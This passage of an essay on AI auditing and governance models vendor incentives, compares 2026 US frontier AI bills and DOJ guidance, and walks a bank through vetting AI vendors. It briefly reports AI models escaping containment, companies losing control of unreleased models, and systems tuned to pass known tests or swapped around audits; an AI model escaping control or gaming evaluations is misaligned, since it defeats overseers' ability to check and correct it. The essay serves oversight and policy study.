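A stricter requirement roughly halves the harm, even though the vendor still does the minimum and the customer is still locked in, so Wijen's warning about strict standards doesn't always hold. This result depends on the model's assumption that extra auditability produces evidence someone can use against the vendor. If the new requirement were mostly paperwork, and α fell from 1 to 0.4 as the floor rose from 0.2 to 0.5, then α × t̄ would still be 0.2, mitigation would still be 0.23, and the bank's customers would be no better off.

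Even useful documentation can be an expensive way to reduce harm. Raising the floor cuts expected harm by 0.18 but raises the vendor's costs by 0.16, so society gains only about 0.02. Easier switching leaves more harm (0.27 against 0.19) but gains society about 0.07 because it costs much less. These figures depend on invented costs and leave out the cost of running either policy, but they show why a regulator should ask what each extra document costs to produce and who will use it.

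### When customers can't see mitigation

The bank can see a vendor's certificate but not how hard the vendor worked to make the ranking fair. The model assumes the bank sees both. It also assumes the bank buys from any vendor that meets the floor, which is odd if the bank can see which vendors are careful.

Suppose instead that customers can't see mitigation but guess it correctly on average. Extra mitigation then no longer persuades them to monitor less, so the vendor loses its bonus for visible care, and H shrinks to p. Solving the equations again gives these results:

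| Case | Harm if customers see mitigation | Harm if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| High switching costs | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Easier switching | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 0 | 0 |
| High switching costs, higher floor | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The main results hold. The vendor still stops at the floor, lock-in still increases harm, and an audit strength of 0.42 still removes it. Easier switching loses the most effect, now cutting harm by 17%, down from 27%. It works entirely through the customer's monitoring, and the vendor has less reason to be careful when the customer can't see the care.

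Customers may also trust a certificate too much, which can be worse than ignoring it. If the bank takes the certificate as proof that the risk is gone, it stops monitoring. Mitigation then falls to 0.18 and harm rises to 0.42, the worst result in any of these cases, however easy it is to switch vendors.

### When auditors or penalties are weak

Δ is how much an audit adds to the vendor's exposure, regardless of the size of the audit industry. Burnat and Davidson accept that an audit can be proxy compliance and that a ceremonial one adds almost nothing to Δ. In the example, a sham audit leaves harm at 0.37 if the bank ignores it, and at 0.42 if the bank believes it and stops monitoring. The reforms in Gujarat, where plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, are one way to make audits add materially to exposure.

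The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the fact that AI safety claims still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select.

An honest audit must also be backed by a penalty, as the Gujarat results suggest. If the penalty were only 0.3, even an audit strength of 1 would leave harm at 0.24 in the case with high switching costs.

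The model's numbers don't come from real vendors, so it isn't evidence that audits eliminate harm. It also covers only a single sale by one vendor with no rivals and no reputation to protect. A careful vendor that expects to sell to the same bank for ten years might do more than the required minimum to win the bank's trust.

Researchers can test the directions, however. If the model is right, giving outsiders better access should shrink the gap between the performance vendors report and the performance others measure. Researchers could also check whether customers who switch suppliers, or gain a legal right to switch, monitor more, and whether vendors then fix more faults. They would have to allow for selection, since risky industries may have both more audits and more harm.

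### Government evaluators or private ones

Congress is considering how to give outsiders this kind of access to frontier model developers. As of early December 2026, none of the three main proposals had become law, and none would apply to the vendor of the complaint software. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

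The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The other two bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require approval before a release, whereas FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

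In the model, government evaluators should produce a large Δ, because the developer doesn't pick them, pay them or decide what they see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's policy blueprint, argues that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

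The arguments against are also practical. The government would have to compete with the developers for the few people who can test these models well. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect 18 months after signing, so most of a law signed in March 2027 would not apply until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. Officials could also use their power to stop dangerous models to threaten companies for political reasons.

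In October, *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had circulated to congressional offices. The bill deals with that last danger at the expense of the others. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". New York's emissions garages competed in much the same way, but the state fixed their prices.

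Blocking a model would also be hard under Anthropic's draft. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. If he is right, the draft is weak on both Δ and λF. Evaluators would have little reason to look hard, and their findings would be difficult to use.

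The draft would make outside evaluation a legal duty, and companies could start without waiting for a licensing office to open. Hashim also credits it with good provisions on security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. Judicial review is a reasonable safeguard against an administration that wants to punish a particular company, and he describes Anthropic as a target of "a capricious executive branch". But judges could still review the government's decisions if evaluators needed a licence, so the wish for judicial review doesn't explain why the draft let evaluators certify themselves.

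The draft also requires less than Anthropic's published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, at least in its wording. The policy says developers should engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator", but under the draft, evaluators would judge their own qualifications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft translated ideas the company had advocated for months and didn't include everything it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz answers that a company shows what it is prepared to accept when it circulates a bill.

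Developers may have outside auditors before Congress decides anything. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a federal body that deals with advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer can choose its own auditor, this could add much less to Δ than one would expect from the number of new contracts.

Senators have discussed another approach, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would raise the minimum standard for auditability, but developers would still assemble the evidence. Officials would have an audit right only if they could also run their own tests.

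The EU's AI Act contains both approaches. Providers of some high-risk systems may carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and Burnat and Davidson count documents that the provider controls as auditability (t). For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office may demand information and run its own evaluations, which can raise Δ if the office has enough skilled staff.

### Incident reporting

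A duty to report incidents gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on an audit. The model adds μ × ρ to the vendor's exposure, where ρ is the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on, and μ is the penalty that follows. In the example, reporting alone removes all the harm if μ × ρ reaches 0.42. With a penalty of 1, the regulator would need usable reports of 42% of incidents. If it received them for only 10%, the penalty would have to be 4.2.

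The SAFE AI Act would require incident reporting and impose civil penalties for violations, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An earlier House draft, from which FRONTIER grew, includes "critical safety incident" among its defined terms, according to Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The AI Act also requires reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

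The weakness of incident reporting is that the company usually knows first and can decide not to call the event an incident. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its co-signers wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. A company that stays silent risks a penalty only if somebody else finds out. Reporting therefore works better alongside evaluators or whistleblowers, who can reveal what a company left out.

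For the complaint software, ρ could be close to zero even with an honest vendor, since nobody may notice a buried complaint.

### Liability for outcomes

Under outcome-linked liability, the vendor pays when its product does harm, whatever its records contain. The model adds a separate amount, λ_O·F_O, to the vendor's exposure, and an amount of 0.42 would again be enough in the example. A vendor can't reduce this exposure by keeping thinner records, so it still has a reason to be careful when audits are poor. Liability also lets the vendor choose how to prevent harm, which is useful when regulators don't know what works.

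The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke out of a test and damaged another company's systems, the developer couldn't avoid paying by showing that it had followed its framework. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a separate House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, would give the other duties consequences. But it says the blueprint it reviewed offers a principle without a workable standard.

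Developers can object that they would pay for harms that no reasonable care could have prevented, and that fear of lawsuits may keep useful products off the market. Liability is also a limited deterrent. A vendor with $2 million in assets has no more to lose from a $50 million judgment than from a $2 million one. Someone also has to trace the harm to the product, which is much easier after an attack on a company's computers than after a buried complaint.

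European law doesn't go as far as the model's version. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would only have made fault easier to prove. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but the person harmed must still prove a defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a link between the two.

### Making it easier to leave

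Portability rules reduce s. They might require vendors to let customers take their data, settings and test cases with them, or to use interfaces that work with a rival's product. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of federal bills doesn't mention any such rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires large online platforms to offer some portability, but Burnat and Davidson note that it isn't a portability regime for AI.

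Easier switching also does little if the harm falls mostly on someone else, as it does with buried complaints. In the example, the customer bears the full loss, so κ is 1. Suppose the bank bears only a fifth of it. With easy switching, the bank's reason to monitor is then

κ × δ/(1 + s) = 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1

which is the same as for a locked-in customer that bears the whole loss. Expected harm is back at 0.37, although the bank could leave at any time.

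### Who can raise the floor later

Companies help to set the floor that the model takes as given. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, had become law. A floor that companies already meet gives them no reason to improve, though it may stop them from getting worse.

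It therefore matters who can raise the minimum requirements when models become more dangerous. Anthropic's draft wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB-53, so stricter rules would need another act of Congress. Supporters of a single national law argue that developers shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different ones, and Anthropic's published policy is that any override should be "surgical". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after safety advocates objected, Cimino said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company promised to revise it.

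Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could tighten those limits without a new law, but a later administration could loosen them just as easily.

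## What evidence a buyer or regulator should ask for

None of the federal bills would cover the vendor of the complaint software, so the bank has to demand evidence itself. A vendor with a symbolic programme can supply plenty of documents, so the bank should prioritise the evidence that such a vendor would find hardest to produce.

### How far one document should change the bank's mind

Suppose 40% of vendors have a substantive programme, one that changes what they do and reduces harm. Of these, 95% hold a certificate, but so do 85% of the rest. (All the probabilities here are invented for illustration.) Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a certified vendor is substantive:

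(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 43%

The certificate has moved the bank's estimate by three percentage points. Now suppose the bank runs a test that 90% of substantive vendors pass and only 30% of the others do. For a vendor that passes, the estimate rises much further:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 67%

Collecting more certificates is a poor substitute for the test. Five certificates like the first would raise the estimate to only 54%, even if they were independent. In practice they may not be, because the same documents could satisfy all five auditors.

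A missing certificate is more informative. Only 5% of substantive vendors lack one, compared with 15% of the others, so the estimated chance that a vendor is substantive falls from 40% to 18% if it has no certificate. The bank could reasonably use certificates to decide whom to question first, but a careful young company may not have paid for one yet.

The bank also has to decide whether it is worse to reject a substantive vendor or to accept a symbolic one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compares the starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the bank buys only from vendors that pass its test, it rejects 10% of the substantive ones and accepts 30% of the symbolic ones. A higher pass mark would let fewer symbolic vendors through but reject more substantive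 ones. The bank can presume that a vendor is competent if its software books meeting rooms, but if the software decides whose complaint gets read, the bank should set the pass mark before it sees any results and require the vendor to prove its competence.

### From weak evidence to strong

| Evidence | What to request | A good answer | How a vendor can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and badges | The AI policy and the certificate number | The certifier confirms the certificate and its own accreditation | Buy a template |
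| The full audit report | The scope, the excluded controls and every exception | The product is in scope, and each exception has an explanation | Narrow the scope, or hire a lenient auditor |
| Decision records | A list of all releases, with the original messages for any that a review changed, delayed or stopped | Dates match the public release notes, and the change cost the vendor something | Relabel an ordinary delay as a safety decision |
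| Findings and repair times | Every fault found, with the dates it was opened and closed | Serious faults close fastest, and old ones have a reason | Log only trivial faults, or close them without a repair |
| Tests on the buyer's own use | A test account and permission to use the buyer's cases | The software holds up on the hardest cases | Tune the software to the test |
| Unannounced checks | The right to test any version on any day | Results match those of the announced tests | Recognise the tester's account |
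| Outcomes with a comparison | Rates of harm with and without the control | A fair comparison group and a measure chosen in advance | Pick the best period, customers or measure |

The order is a rule of thumb, because different evidence exposes different failures. Decision records can show that nobody acts on a review, but a sincere vendor with the wrong test set will still have excellent records. A test on the bank's own complaints would reveal that problem, but not whether anyone will test the next version.

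A vendor may truthfully answer that no review has ever changed a release. If a working review would hold back one release in ten, the chance that it holds back none of 24 is

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8%

so a vendor with 24 smooth releases should have to explain them. For a vendor with only three releases the chance is 73%, and the answer means little. The bank should pick the releases it wants to examine from the full list, since a vendor left to choose will send its best story.

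To check repairs, the bank can pick three faults the vendor has marked as closed and try to reproduce them. This takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on anyone's paperwork.

Test results need more care, because they depend heavily on how hard the tester tried. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. Testers put an email address into the model's input and counted how often the model later disclosed it. Without further encouragement, it never did. With one example of a model giving such an address away, it did so in 51% of trials, and with three examples, in 84%. A vendor could truthfully report 0%, or an average of 45%, which describes none of the three conditions. A buyer should ask for the worst result and the conditions that produced it.

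Eticas sells AI audits. The paper acknowledges that the figures come from a published benchmark, not from an audit of a live system. The figures support the point about test conditions but don't describe current models. The same worked example also lists a third way for personal data to leak, from one customer to another, and openly notes that Eticas had no test for it yet. Buyers should ask every vendor for a list of known but untested risks.

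Unannounced checks can catch a vendor that prepares for inspections. Suppose the vendor runs a careful version of its software for the three months around the annual audit and a worse version for the other nine months. A test on a random day would have a 75% chance of reaching the worse version, and two tests on separate random days would have a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. The buyer should run these tests from an ordinary employee's account so that the vendor can't easily distinguish them from normal use.

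Outcome data are the strongest evidence, but few vendors will have them. Suppose 10% of substantive vendors can show a fair comparison of outcomes, and only 2% of the others can. Seeing one then raises the bank's estimate that a vendor is substantive from 40% to 77%, while not seeing one lowers it only to 38%. The bank should therefore always ask for outcome data, but shouldn't reject a vendor just for lacking them.

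### How American prosecutors judge a compliance programme

Prosecutors face a similar problem when a company under criminal investigation points to its compliance programme as a reason for leniency. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists the questions they use to decide whether the programme was real. The answers can affect the form of any prosecution, the size of the penalty, and whether the company must accept an outside monitor.

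US Justice Department prosecutors start by asking whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The second question is meant to separate working programmes from what the department calls a "paper program".

A bank could usefully ask many of the same detailed questions. Prosecutors ask whether compliance concerns ever led to deals that were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized". They also ask how often compliance staff leave, and whether and why managers refused their requests for resources. If a bank had asked the complaint vendor these questions in the first year, it would have learned that the vendor's bias reviewer couldn't stop a release.

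The department also suggests that a company test its hotline by tracking a report from start to finish. The bank can do the same by sending a real fault through the vendor's ordinary support channel and seeing who reads it, how long they take and whether the software changes. Prosecutors also ask whether the company has the right to audit its suppliers and whether it has ever used that right. Many contracts include this right, but it requires nothing of the vendor unless the customer uses it.

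For AI, the department asks how quickly a company can detect and correct bad decisions, and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to judge the system. The complaint software would be judged differently if the bank's staff were already overlooking badly written complaints before the bank started using it.

Under the department's principles, misconduct doesn't by itself prove that a compliance programme failed. If the programme caught the misconduct in time to put it right, prosecutors should see that as a strong sign that it was working. A vendor with a long list of faults that it found and fixed may therefore deserve more trust than one with a clean record.

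In a memo of 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche added guidance specifically on AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the AI to do, what warnings they received and what the system then did. The memo singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which the model provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. A company may choose it to protect privacy, but prosecutors will ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

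The bank can therefore pick one complaint from last March and ask the vendor to show which version of the software ranked it, what settings it used, and who had last changed those settings. This is a simple request, but a vendor would find it hard to fake the answer. A vendor that keeps proper records can answer within a day or so, but one that writes its records before audits will struggle because it didn't know which complaint the bank would choose.

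The memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular record-keeping method. But *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors won't accept an instruction to an AI system to "follow the law" as proof of an effective programme. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the guidance, said in the Department of Justice's announcement (2026) that companies should "welcome independent testing".

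The 2024 questions come from topics that prosecutors have often found relevant, not from a study of which answers distinguish real programmes from paper ones. A bank using them also can't compel a company to hand over its emails, as prosecutors can. The questions are public, so a consultant can prepare a file that answers them. The department says they are neither a checklist nor a formula, and a buyer who used them as either would lose much of their value.

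### When testing from the outside is not enough

A customer with an ordinary account has black-box access, meaning it can submit inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with three other kinds. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and allows further training. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as the code, the training data and the developer's own test results.

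Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access can mislead. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, auditors can search for failures much more efficiently. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show. Developers worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk, including letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's system without being able to copy the model.

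*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a stronger case for black-box testing and treats it as the minimum access every auditor should get. Black-box testing gives auditors evidence from the system itself, which a document about the system can't do. Auditors can reuse the same test after the vendor replaces the model, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. But the test can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Both papers accept that querying a model is sometimes not enough, so they disagree less than the first one's title suggests. They differ on how often auditors need more than query access.

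How much access a buyer or regulator should ask for depends on the fault they are looking for. With black-box access, the bank can compare how its software ranks well-written and badly written complaints. Finding out what a frontier model could do if a thief stole the weights and retrained it requires more than black-box access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders' access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to querying the model. It treats timely query access as the minimum, preferably with settings that auditors can adjust, such as the model's reasoning effort. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that more data or computing power may make some important audits possible even when a company refuses deeper access. The bank is well placed here because it has years of real complaints that no outside auditor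 could obtain. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), no one party sees everything, because a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that controlled tests miss.

Some auditors never test the system themselves. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor checks the company's evidence. They worked for BABL AI, a firm that audits hiring tools, and they favour verification because it is more efficient and because, they argue, an auditor who runs the tests may lack the distance to judge their quality. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

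That argument for verification is reasonable when the company has a capable testing team. At the complaint vendor, an auditor using this approach would have correctly confirmed that the software scored 94% on the wrong complaints. A buyer reading an audit report should therefore find out which approach the auditor took and what access they had. If the report doesn't include this, the buyer can't tell what a clean result means.

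### Questions for whoever sells the framework

A buyer can also question the organisation behind the certificate, and so can a vendor that is thinking of paying for one.

How many applicants fail? The failure rate limits how much a certificate can reveal. If 40% of applicants are substantive and 2% fail, then even if every failure was deserved, the share of substantive companies among those certified is at most

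40 / 98 ≈ 41%

The ceiling would be 45% at the 12% failure rate TRUSTe claimed for its privacy seal. A certifier can fairly reply that weak companies don't apply, or that applicants improve before they pass. It should then be able to say how many applicants withdrew, how many passed at the first attempt and what the others had to change. "We work with clients until they succeed" is a bad answer unless someone other than the certifier decides when a client has succeeded.

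A buyer should ask who pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays it only for the audit and strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. The second arrangement is far more common, so the buyer should also ask what the safeguards are, whether the auditor sells consulting or software to the same client, and what share of the auditor's clients come through one referral partner.

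A buyer or regulator should ask who rechecks the auditor's work. Ideally, a body repeats a random sample of audits and publishes how often the results differed. If it only reads the auditor's files, it may miss the same things the auditor missed. Lam and colleagues cite Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" to describe how trust moves from companies to their auditors, who then need auditing themselves. Rechecking the product can end that regress sooner than adding another layer of file review.

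A buyer or regulator should ask for a study showing that the framework has an effect. The seller will probably offer customer testimonials or a survey of satisfied managers, but a useful study has a comparison group and measures something other than adoption. No AI scheme is known to have such a study, so it would be an unusually good answer for a seller to admit this and describe a trial it has started. A seller that claims its framework has been proved to reduce harm should have to produce a study of this kind.

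### Reviewing a hiring tool

Suppose the bank also wants software to screen applicants for jobs in its branches. Hartwell, an invented vendor, offers a tool with a filter that rejects unsuitable applications and a model that scores the rest. The bank starts with an estimate of 40% and updates it after each reply.

| What the bank learned | Chance of this from a substantive vendor | Chance from any other vendor | Estimate afterwards |
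|---|---|---|---|
| Hartwell has an AI policy and a certificate | 95% | 85% | 43% |
| The certificate covers the scoring model but not the filter | 50% | 60% | 38% |
| A review delayed one of 24 releases by five weeks | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| Hartwell repairs most faults within 12 days, but one serious fault has been open for 13 months | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| A career break sharply lowers an applicant's chances | 20% | 60% | 33% |

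The most encouraging evidence was that Hartwell had delayed a release. Hartwell's reviewer had found that the model marked down applicants from two postcodes, and internal messages showed that the sales director argued for releasing it anyway and lost. A customer cancelled its order because of the delay. A vendor could have forged these records, but the dates matched the public release notes, and the former customer confirmed the account by phone.

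For the last test, the bank copied 300 old applications, changing only the work history in each copy to include two years at home with a child. Hartwell's tool put forward 120 of the originals and 78 of the copies. Hartwell's published bias audit had reported an impact ratio of 0.86 for women. It missed this gap because it covered only the scoring model, and the filter was rejecting people before the model scored them.

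The final figure of 33% is a rough estimate because the bank guessed every percentage in the two middle columns. If it had guessed that 30% of substantive vendors would fail the last test, instead of 20%, the result would have been 43%. The calculation also treats the five findings as independent, although the release records and the repair times came from the same system. It is mainly useful because the bank's staff have to estimate, for each document, how likely a careless vendor would have been to send it. People who disagree about the vendor can then see which document they disagree about.

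The bank has found a fault and shouldn't use this version of Hartwell's tool, whatever it thinks of the company's governance programme. It should give the same pairs of applications to its own recruiters, who may penalise career breaks just as heavily. Then it should tell Hartwell what it found without sharing the test applications. If Hartwell traces the problem to the filter and repairs it within a few weeks, the bank can test the new version on 300 fresh applications. If Hartwell sends a revised fairness policy instead, that is strong evidence that its programme is symbolic.

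If the bank buys the tool, the contract should give the bank notice of each new version, the right to test without warning, and enough stored data to reconstruct any rejection. The bank could also use the tool on a random half of applicants while recruiters screen the rest as before. After six months, it could compare outcomes for the two groups, using data that Hartwell could not have supplied. A regulator could run the same pairs through the tool at several employers to find out whether the fault lies in the product or in one customer's settings.

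### One day for a small buyer

A company with 40 employees can't do all this, but it can do the most useful parts in a day. It can skip the policies, but a week beforehand it should email the vendor to ask for the certificate's scope, a list of recent releases that a review changed, the worst test result on record, and a test account.

The first hour goes on reading the replies, mainly to see whether the product is in scope. The rest of the morning should go on testing. Two people can write 50 pairs of cases that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, and run them all. If a fault affects one case in 20, the chance that at least one of 50 pairs reveals it is

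1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A morning's testing finds common faults but will probably miss rare ones. The chance of finding a fault that affects one case in 100 is only 39%.

In the afternoon, the company should ask to speak to whoever reviews releases, if possible without a salesperson on the call. It should ask when they last stopped a release and what happened next, which is hard to answer well from a script. The company should spend the last hour on the contract. The most important term is notice of new versions, so that the company can run its 50 pairs again. A small customer may not get every clause it wants. A trade association could negotiate for all its members and share a larger set of tests among them, though it would need to keep replacing the cases as vendors learned them.

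### Whether asking for more creates more paperwork

Vendors object that every request for evidence produces another document, and research on decoupling supports them. If 200 customers each send a yearly questionnaire that takes ten hours to complete, the vendor spends 2,000 hours a year on answers, roughly one full-time job that could have gone to testing the software. Small vendors suffer most, since a large one can hire a department to write answers. The Department of Justice allows for this by accepting that a small organisation may be less formal and use fewer resources.

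The objection applies mainly to documents that a vendor writes for the buyer. Any vendor that does the governance work already has a release log, a list of faults and the messages about a delayed release, and can send them in minutes. In a test, the buyer does most of the work. The bank could replace its questionnaire with a request for four existing records and a test account, which would leave both sides with less paperwork.

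Some of the problem would remain, because once enough buyers ask about delayed releases, some vendors will stage one. If half of the vendors without a substantive programme could show a delayed release, instead of 20%, that evidence would raise a buyer's estimate that a programme is substantive from 40% to only 44%, instead of 67%. Staging a delay costs more than editing a policy, so the practice should spread slowly, but buyers will have to vary what they ask for and choose their samples at random.

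The bank can also apply the test to its own vendor reviews. If they have never changed, delayed or stopped a purchase, its vendors will have noticed, and the bank is probably collecting documents for its own files.
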